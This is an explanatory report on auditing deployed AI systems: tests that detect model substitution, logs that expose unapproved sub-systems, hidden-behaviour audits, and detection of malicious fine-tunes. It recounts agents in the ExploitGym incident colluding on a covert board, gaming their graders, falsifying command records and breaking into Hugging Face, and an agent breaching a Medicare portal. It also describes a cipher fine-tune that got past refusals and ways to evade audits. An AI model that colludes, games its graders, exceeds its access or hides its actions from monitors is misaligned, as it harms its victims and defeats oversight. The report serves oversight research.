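Suppose two answers from the same source match at 40% of positions on average. If answers from different sources also match at 40%, the gap is zero. If they match at 35%, the gap is 0.10. The auditor can shuffle the answers between the sets many times, recalculating the gap each time, to learn how large a gap chance alone would produce. If the real gap exceeds 95% of the gaps from shuffled answers, the auditor concludes that the sources differ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

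*DiFR* (2025), a later paper on checking AI outputs, points out that the test needs only text, so it can be used on closed models. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% when the model's developer or host had compressed the model or watermarked its text. For most replacements by an entirely different model, it detected the change every time, though replacements within Meta's Llama family were harder to detect.

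In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 interfaces through which nine companies offered Llama models, and it flagged 11 of the interfaces. Each audit cost less than $1. One host's version of a Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Every interface from Together AI passed. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded that company and state that nobody there saw the results before publication.

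### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Repeating the same prompts makes an audit easy to notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this by sending each prompt to the interface only once. The prompts come from real conversations, so the audit looks like ordinary traffic.

The auditor runs a trusted copy of the reference model on its own machine and generates 100 answers to each prompt. It scores each answer by how improbable its words are under the reference model, then finds where the interface's single answer ranks among the 100. If the interface serves the same model, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread evenly over 100 prompts. If they cluster at one end or in the middle, the interface is probably serving something else.

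Zhu and colleagues also considered hosts that replace the model for only some requests. They averaged the detection rate over every share of requests affected, from none to all. By this measure, the test detected hidden instructions designed to remove a model's safeguards 86% to 90% of the time. It detected compression to 4 bits per parameter 39% to 64% of the time and mostly missed compression to 8 bits.

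The test also detected fine-tuning on just 500 examples during the first pass through the data. It worked both with harmful examples and with Alpaca, the dataset of ordinary instructions that weakened models' safeguards in Qi and colleagues' experiments. This sensitivity would help an overseer who wants to know about any retraining.

The test flagged two of four live interfaces, both serving a small Llama model. When the researchers ran the same model on a different type of processor, the test raised a false alarm in 6% to 9% of trials, slightly above the intended 5%.

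The main requirement is computing power, since each audit needs 10,000 answers from the local copy. The auditor also needs the reference model's parameters, so it could test a firm that had fine-tuned an open-weight model and handed over the approved version, but not one that had fine-tuned a closed model on the provider's servers.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test closed models using obscure facts. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly but guess inconsistently about very obscure ones. The test uses questions between these extremes, which one model answers the same way every time while others answer differently. The answer may be wrong, as long as the model keeps repeating it. For example, GPT-5.4's stored answer for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane is 126°C.

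The auditor asks the reference model to propose such questions and keeps those it answers consistently. The auditor then asks them again to measure how often the model's answers differ from its stored ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they differed on 1.3% of 224 questions. Because that estimate is uncertain, the method uses a cautious upper bound, here about 4.4%. The auditor would then flag an interface that gave a different answer to 16 or more of the 224 questions, or about 7%.

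Fang and colleagues tested 16 models in this way, using between 105 and 681 questions for each. They concentrated on replacements that were cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price class. The method detected all 155 replacements and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself. Sixteen checks are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since the true rate could be as high as 17% (95% upper bound). Another 28 checks in September 2026 also produced no false alarms, which lowers the bound to about 7%.

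The method missed 13 of 85 replacements by a more expensive model, because a stronger model can often answer the weaker model's questions correctly. A customer might not mind getting a better model than it paid for, but an overseer would, because nobody has reviewed how the replacement handles patients' questions.

A host might also use the substitute for only part of its traffic. In simulations based on stored answers, the best of eight combinations detected this 95% of the time when 15% of requests went to the substitute. The necessary share ranged from 15% to 34% for cheap substitutes and from 22% to 55% for substitutes of the same class. All these figures require two rounds of questions. For the patient-advice firm, 15% of traffic is 1,500 answers a day, so a substitute that handled a few hundred could easily go undetected.

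Fang and colleagues then audited relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. Across six relay platforms, 7 of 28 interfaces gave answers inconsistent with the advertised model. Six of the seven were advertised as Claude models. In the worst case, the interface's answers differed from the stored answers 47.9% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the real model. A wider survey of eleven platforms flagged 12 of 42 interfaces.

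On seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two price levels, the method flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive version on one. This pattern is consistent with deliberate substitution to save money, but Fang and colleagues say independent evidence would be needed to establish the cause.

An audit cost $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive of the original models to test, and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra. Preparing questions for six flagship models cost another $7.07 in total, and an auditor can reuse them as long as the reference model stays the same.

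### A model's favourite choices

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026), Miao, Huang and colleagues use an even simpler signal. A language model asked to pick a letter, number or colour tends to choose some options more often than others, and these options differ between models. They ask the interface five such questions, 50 times each. They then compare how often it picks each option with the frequencies in 1,000 answers per question from the reference model, and combine the five comparisons into one result.

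The researchers tried this on 16 models, substituting each for every other, for a total of 240 combinations. In a closer study of four models, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct on average. However, only one sixteenth of the cases in that average involved an honest interface, so the false-alarm rate could have been as high as 8%. For those four models, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and collecting the reference answers cost at most $0.96.

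The method can also suggest which model the relay is using instead. With ten answers per question, it identified the substitute 99.9% of the time in simulations when the substitute was among the 15 candidates. It can also estimate the share of substituted traffic, though Miao and colleagues demonstrated this only in simulations with a constant share. They did not audit any live relays.

| Test | Access | Requests | Controlled results | Live interfaces flagged | Cost per audit |
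|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Text from the interface and the reference | About 250 to each | Median of 77.4% of alterations detected | 11 of 31 | Under $1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Text from the interface; the reference model's parameters | 100, plus 10,000 local answers | Fine-tuning detected early; most 8-bit compression missed | 2 of 4 | Mainly local computing |
| Fang and colleagues | Text from the interface and the reference | 105 to 681 questions, in batches of ten | 155 of 155 replacements detected; no false alarms in 16 checks | 7 of 28 | $0.67 or less for the models priced |
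| Miao and colleagues | Text from the interface and the reference | 250, plus 5,000 once for the reference | Over 99.5% of decisions correct for four models | None tested | $0.003 to $0.048 for four models |

The detection rates aren't directly comparable, because Gao and colleagues' 77.4% is for subtle changes to the same model, while the last two rows are for complete replacements. For example, nine compressed versions of models all passed Fang and colleagues' test.

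### Differences that are not breaches

All four methods test for a difference from the reference model, and many differences are harmless. When Zhu and colleagues applied the 2024 test to one host, the test flagged the host's interface every time because the host left out a space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the test flagged the interface 21% of the time.

System prompts cause a bigger problem, because almost every deployer writes its own. Miao and colleagues changed the instructions or settings of four models without changing the models themselves. Their test almost always flagged DeepSeek's model after moderate changes, such as a request for direct answers, and always flagged GPT-6 Sol after larger ones, such as a neutral persona. Fang and colleagues ran the 2024 test on five models under six sets of instructions and settings, and it raised 29 false alarms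 in 30 trials. Their own method raised none, even when the instructions described a medical triage service.

The knowledge test's insensitivity to instructions is useful to a customer checking a relay but can be a weakness for an overseer. If someone at the patient-advice firm told the model to avoid unnecessary referrals, its knowledge of boiling points would probably stay the same while its breach rate rose. Zhu and colleagues' test and Miao and colleagues' would be more likely to detect this, and an auditor could run one of them alongside the knowledge test. If the model passes only the knowledge test, a change in the instructions or settings is a likely explanation, though fine-tuning could produce the same pattern.

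An approved fine-tune also differs from the original model. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on programming data and could detect the change from how it continued Wikipedia passages. If the auditor compared the firm's model with the provider's original, the test could flag it at every audit even though the firm had done nothing wrong. The auditor should therefore compare it with the approved fine-tuned version, and should collect reference answers from each new version while the overseer reviews it for approval. If the auditor relies on a copy the firm provides later, the firm could hand over a model that has already drifted.

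Reference answers also go out of date when a provider changes its own service. Fang and colleagues retested 11 official interfaces after 179 days, and 10 still matched their original answers. The eleventh served a model called GLM-5, and its rate of disagreement with its stored answers had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. An auditor who had not rechecked the reference could have accused an honest host of substitution.

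*AgentProv* (2026) comes closer to measuring conduct. It audits AI agents by comparing how often each one chooses each tool in a fixed set of situations. The patient-advice firm's system makes a similar choice when it sends an answer or holds it for a clinician, and someone posing as a patient can see which it did. Suppose the approved version holds a certain dosing question 90% of the time and the current system holds it 70% of the time. With enough repetitions, the test would detect this difference, which bears directly on the agreed standard. But like a distance tolerance, it would also count a change towards more caution as a difference.

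### Conduct that an audit never meets

A short audit can easily miss rare behaviour. If the firm's model gives bad advice about only one drug, and that drug comes up in 1 question in 2,000, an audit with 250 typical questions has a 12% chance of including a question about the drug. An audit with only unrelated questions, such as ones about boiling points or favourite colours, would never include one.

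A test may still detect that someone has retrained the model, without waiting for the bad advice to appear, because fine-tuning tends to change answers on unrelated subjects. But the test fails if the firm leaves the main model unchanged and sends questions about that drug to another one. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that when routing depends on the subject, their estimate of the share of queries sent to a substitute model may not represent the traffic as a whole.

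Tests also lose value when a deployer can recognise them. If a medical chatbot is asked for its favourite colour 50 times, the requests are obviously not from a patient, and a dishonest firm could send them to the approved model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. An honest firm's product might refuse to answer such questions. Fang and colleagues' method excludes missing answers, so it could not score a product that refused every chemistry question.

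This problem has partial remedies. Fang and colleagues generate new questions for each reference model. In a smaller experiment with five models, they also reworded the questions as ordinary requests sent one at a time, and still detected all ten replacements. For the patient-advice firm, the auditor could ask about drug half-lives, which would attract less attention than boiling points. Zhu and colleagues use real conversations, which are probably the hardest to spot, but they did not test their method against a host that knew exactly how it worked. Such a host could pick out the prompts most likely to expose it and have the genuine model answer them.

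### Using model tests to decide when to read more

The overseer can run these tests every week because they require few resources, but a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise two or three false alarms a year. After each flag, the overseer can restore the larger sample and use the cumulative sum test to determine whether breaches have increased.

Suppose the overseer normally reads 20 answers a day and raises this to 200 after a flag. If a change in the model raises the breach rate to 0.5% and the next weekly test detects it, the change goes unnoticed for three or four days on average. The cumulative sum test then takes about 12 more days. In total, patients receive roughly 790 answers that breach the standard, compared with 6,100 if the overseer had kept reading 20 a day. If each false alarm leads to 12 days of extra reading, false alarms use up about 290 of the roughly 3,300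 hours that the smaller sample saves each year.

This arrangement doesn't help when breaches rise for reasons the model test can't detect. For example, clinicians might begin approving answers without reading them, or more patients might start asking for individual advice. If the overseer read 20 answers a day, it would still take about 122 days to detect a rise in the breach rate to 0.5% from such causes. To detect it within 30 days, the overseer would have to keep reading about 80 answers a day, however many model tests the firm had passed.

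## Finding a part of the system that nobody approved

Testing from outside works best when a change affects most of a system's answers. But suppose the patient-advice firm trains a version of its model for one client, a chain of clinics, and never tells the overseer. An auditor posing as an ordinary patient will reach only the main model, which is still approved. The overseer needs access to the firm's records or the provider's to find the clinics' version.

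### What counts as a divergent sub-system

A divergent sub-system is a part of a deployed system that meets two conditions:

1. It departs from the agreed standard.
2. No review approved it in its present form.

The unapproved part can be a model, a prompt, a route that some requests take, or a group of agents. The overseer has to identify it by how it produces answers, not by whether the answers are bad. Otherwise anyone could collect the firm's ten worst answers, call them a part, and report a breach rate of 100%.

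The agreed limit also has to apply to each part separately. Otherwise, a large part with a low breach rate could keep the overall rate under the limit even if a small part had a very high one. Here, a part departs from the standard if its own breach rate is above 0.1%.

Nobody approved the clinics' model, but it still meets the standard if it holds dosing advice for a clinician as reliably as the approved model does. The overseer can only find out by testing it, so in practice the overseer searches for unapproved parts first and then tests them.

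Many products send requests to a backup model when the main one is overloaded. Suppose the overseer approved this fallback route last year and the firm has since switched to a cheaper backup. Nobody has reviewed the new model, so it is divergent if it exceeds the limit, even though the route itself was approved. If the original backup exceeded the limit, the fault would lie with the review, and the overseer would at least know to look there.

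The firm might also have an approved agent that handles repeat prescriptions, creates helper agents and writes their instructions. If the approval set limits on the helpers' instructions and tools, it covers any helper within those limits. If the reviewers looked only at the original agent, nobody has approved the helpers. A helper that sends dosing advice because its instructions omit the rule about clinicians is a divergent sub-system, even if it exists for only two minutes.

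The hardest case is a group of agents that share a channel nobody intended. Each agent may run the approved model with the approved prompt, but suppose they can all write to one file. One agent leaves a note there that patients prefer direct answers about doses, and other agents read it and act on it. Testing any one agent on its own would reveal nothing wrong, because the unapproved part is the group together with its channel.

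### Why averages hide it

Suppose the clinics' model handles 1% of the firm's traffic, or 100 answers a day, and 5% of those answers are breaches. It adds only 0.05 percentage points to the firm's overall breach rate, which is

(1 − w) × r₀ + w × r₁

where w is the part's share of traffic, r₁ is its breach rate and r₀ is the breach rate of everything else. If the rest of the system has a breach rate of 0.05%, the overall rate is 0.0995%. The firm still meets its contract, while the clinics' patients receive breaches at fifty times the agreed limit.

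An overseer who watches the overall breach rate would take a long time to notice a rise from 0.05% to 0.0995%. With the cautious threshold of ln 20,000, the cumulative sum test needs about 52,000 checked answers to detect it. At 200 checked answers a day, that takes about 260 days, during which the clinics' patients receive about 1,300 answers that breach the standards.

If the overseer knows that the clinics have their own model, the problem is much easier. A sample of 59 answers from that model has a 95% chance of containing a breach, and reading it takes about three hours. A model with a breach rate of 0.05% would produce a breach in a sample that size only 3% of the time. The overseer should therefore sample each part separately. For a firm with 40 parts, this means reading 2,360 answers, which is still a lot but far fewer than 52,000. Sampling this way also requires a complete list of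 the parts.

### Records of what is running

The overseer can start with an inventory in which the firm lists every model, prompt and route it uses and the date of each approval, but has to compare it with records that someone keeps for another reason, such as bills. A firm that forgot to report the clinics' model, or chose not to, will also have left it off the inventory.

This works very well for a fine-tune of a closed model. The provider trained the model, stores it and charges for its use, so the provider can check the fine-tuned models in the firm's account against the firm's inventory in a few minutes. The clinics' model would appear in the account but not in the inventory.

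A fallback to another company's model is harder to find from the provider's bill, because it only lowers the number of requests billed. Suppose the firm sends patients 10,000 answers a day, 2% of its requests fail, and its software repeats each failed request once. The provider bills it for 10,200 requests. If the firm moves 1% of its answers to another model, that number falls to 10,098. Ordinary variation in failed requests could easily hide the difference of 102. The overseer would do better to ask for the firm's invoices from other AI companies. If the firm runs a model on rented processors, the evidence will be in its cloud bill.

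Bills don't help much with prompts. A longer prompt costs slightly more per request, but an edit that replaces "refer" with "answer" costs nothing.

Signed records give the overseer more detail. Each time a server produces an answer, it writes a short record with the request's number, the time, and fingerprints of the model, the prompt and the answer. A fingerprint is a number computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The server signs the record with a secret key so anyone can later check that nobody has edited it. If each record also includes the fingerprint of the one before, a deleted record leaves a visible gap.

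A signed record can still be false, because the signature only proves who made it. If the firm holds the key, it can sign a statement that the approved model answered when another one did. The provider should therefore hold the key for models it hosts, and isolated hardware could hold it for other models. The unapproved route may also produce no records at all. To catch that, the overseer has to check each answer patients received for a matching record. In the example, this check would flag each of the 100 daily answers from the other model, even though the totals on the bill looked normal.

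### Looking for hidden behaviour in a model

After finding the clinics' model, the overseer could read 59 of its answers. But the experiments on fine-tuning showed that a model can behave well on most subjects and badly on a few. Researchers have therefore tested whether auditors who don't know what to look for can discover what training has done to a model.

Marks and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2025, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in the reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to hide this objective. Other teams, who did not know the objective, tried to find it by questioning the model, examining its internals and searching its training data. Several succeeded, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without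 access to the data failed.

That experiment used a single model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56, all based on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring a country. The researchers trained half of the models on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess to it.

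An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% of the time with the best additional tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings of plain text, which the model under investigation continued.

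Tools that examined the model's internals helped much less. On the easiest group of models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference. A tool that altered the model's internals to make it more honest lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes failed to use good evidence that a tool had produced, so a more capable agent might do better.

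These figures don't include a false-alarm rate, because every model had something to find. The agent would have to make ten guesses even about a harmless fine-tune. Success rates also varied widely between behaviours. With ordinary conversation, the agent identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but excessive deference to users in only 17. For a medical product, deference is probably the more dangerous of the two, since a patient may want the model to agree that a double dose is fine.

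### Comparing a fine-tune with the original

The AuditBench tools that read a model's internals work on one model at a time. The overseer of a fine-tuner can often get the original model too, and so can look for what changed. Model diffing does this by comparing the two models' internals. The auditor runs the same text through both models, records the numbers each computes at its intermediate layers, and subtracts one set from the other. The auditor then tries to work out what the differences represent.

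In principle, this method avoids having to guess the right question. A model that had learned bad advice about one drug might show traces of that drug even in its response to unrelated text. Minder and others found in 2025 that simple techniques can reveal the training data of some models fine-tuned on synthetic documents, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, who take this as a sign that such models are unusually easy to interpret. The method may therefore work less well on a model fine-tuned on a firm's real conversations. It also requires the parameters of both models, and only the provider has those of a closed model.

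An auditor can also compare how the two models behave. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and the agent investigated and scored the fine-tune's risk from 0 to 10. They ran 20 audits on each of eight malicious and five harmless fine-tunes. Content filters on the training data did not expose the attacks.

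One attack taught the model a cipher. The fine-tuned model refused harmful requests in plain English but answered them in the cipher. The agent read three training examples, worked out the cipher, and sent both models an encoded request for bomb-making instructions. The original model did not understand the request, but the fine-tuned model answered it.

The table shows the share of audits of malicious fine-tunes that the agent scored above the threshold. The researchers chose the threshold for each set of tools to produce a given rate of false alarms on the harmless fine-tunes.

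| What the agent could use | Detected with no false alarms | Detected with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| A fixed test of 330 harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| The training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus a version of the fixed test adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% |
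| All of these, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| The training data and questions to both models, with ten audits pooled | 49.4% | 50.7% |

Access to the training data made a large difference, as it did in Marks and colleagues' experiment. Asking questions alone was nearly useless because the agent didn't know what to ask.

The headline detection rate of 56.2% is fragile. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless fine-tunes, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. Allowing it raised detection from 6.2% to 56.2%. The pooled method, in which the agent reads the reports of ten earlier audits and then investigates further itself, looks more dependable. But all the false-alarm rates are based on five harmless fine-tunes, and a sixth might have behaved quite differently.

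Even if the figures are right, most alarms could be false, as with classifiers that look for rare breaches. If 10 of a provider's 1,000 fine-tunes were malicious, the agent would correctly flag about 6 and wrongly flag about 10. Still, a basic audit costs about $1, while the fine-tunes in the experiment cost an average of $120, so a provider could afford to audit every fine-tune.

One harmless fine-tune that scored highly taught a model about the role of proteins in disease. The agent often rated it as dangerous because it classified some of the data as false medical information. An honest medical firm could be wrongly flagged for the same reason. Another high-scoring fine-tune used insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Egler and colleagues counted it as harmless, but Dubiński and colleagues later found that such data can leave a hidden weakness, so some of the apparent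 false alarms may have been correct.

The experiment was about attackers, and Egler and colleagues say ordinary fine-tuning with subtle side effects remains difficult to detect. Their agent looked for harmful answers in general, so to audit the clinics' model it would need questions about the agreed standard, such as a patient asking whether to take two tablets. Egler and colleagues suggest model diffing could improve detection, but they did not test it. Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, and current models might do considerably better.

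### Linking the records of many agents

Auditing individual models doesn't help when every model is the approved one and the problem lies in how agents work together. The overseer then needs logs that connect one agent's activity with another's.

When one agent creates another, the log should record which agent created it and with what instructions. The overseer can then trace any bad answer back to the agent where the instructions first went wrong. Without this record, the number of unexplained agents can grow quickly. If one agent creates three others, and each new agent does the same, there are 364 agents after five rounds, including the first.

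Agents that are supposed to be separate may leave the same file name, password or phrase in several logs. The overseer can search for these matches across sessions and accounts if one party holds all the logs. A provider can't run this search itself when customers keep their own logs.

The overseer can draw the results as a graph, with a point for each agent and a line from each agent to any other that read its message. If the agents are meant to be isolated, the graph should have no lines, so even one line is worth investigating. If they are meant to cooperate, the overseer has to know which lines to expect and look for others. The graph also shows which agents had the most influence, and therefore which to stop first.

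### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of such a group arose inside a provider rather than a deployer. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit known software vulnerabilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but some broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

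METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out an investigation in which a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that had found one another through a message board they had improvised in a store of software packages. Between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents on the board had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them.

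The group was a small minority of the agents in the test, but it had a clear structure. METR matched messages on the board with the agents that wrote and read them. One agent had become a coordinator and, while active, sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work from the coordinator, either directly or through other agents.

Finding the participants was easy once OpenAI knew about the board. A search for the board's location turned up 1,196 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning. METR checked the coverage by tracing 100 random messages, and estimated that the agents in its collection had written well over 95% of the board's messages. But nobody could run that search without knowing where the board was. Agents also communicated in other places, including a smaller board they had set up about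 five hours earlier.

In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. METR found only small, obvious tests of this trick but could not rule out subtler uses. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that no observed attempt to manipulate these records affected the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors see. The two reports may cover different runs. Either way, an overseer should keep logs where the agents can't change them.

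The volume of records was another problem. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, and had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled its team.

### What revealed the group

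Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity in the company's research systems, but at first nobody connected this with Hugging Face.

Comparing the two companies' records revealed the connection on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI might have discovered the group anyway, because the alert of 19 July did not depend on Hugging Face's announcement, but by then the attack had been over for six days.

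OpenAI had also seen parts of the problem earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and unauthorized internet access. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the package store. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

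Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. It also says its incident leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication in early July. So OpenAI's monitoring had detected an unapproved channel before the attack, but no rule required the run to stop when one was found. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

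OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly. But the company made the claim after studying the incident, and a system can look more effective on a case its designers already know than it would on a new one.

OpenAI's inventory was also incomplete. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down everything that used the family of research models behind most of the attack. On 29 July the company found and shut down one more version, which had been handling little traffic. Finding it took six more days even though OpenAI owned the models and the servers and was searching urgently. An overseer who asks a deployer for a list should expect similar omissions, even from an honest firm.

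The incident doesn't show how often groups like this form in commercial products. The agents were running without the safeguards that customers' products normally have, and one of the models had special training in persistence and in working with other agents. In preliminary tests, the agents' tendency to break into computer systems fell more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its own products. But few deployers could search their logs as thoroughly as OpenAI did.

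### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that a review OpenAI began after the Hugging Face incident uncovered an earlier break-in. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in an internal test got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public information, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

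The dates come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company e-mailed the agency that runs Medicare 29 days later, on 10 September. OpenAI told the Australian government that it had spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The message went to a public mailbox for security tips, and the agency's staff first saw it on 11 September.

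Unlike Hugging Face, the Australian agency had not noticed its intruders. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the access "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's e-mail. An overseer that relies on complaints from victims would have missed it.

The review covered billions of agent runs. According to the same report, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to go through 50 petabytes of data with about 7,000 processors, and had notified over 100 organisations of incidents. Few overseers could pay for that, but they could search a smaller deployer's records for much less if the records still existed. If OpenAI had deleted its internal records after 30 days, as Anthropic does with customers' unflagged text, its records of the Medicare break-in would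 have disappeared around 19 July, a day before it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.
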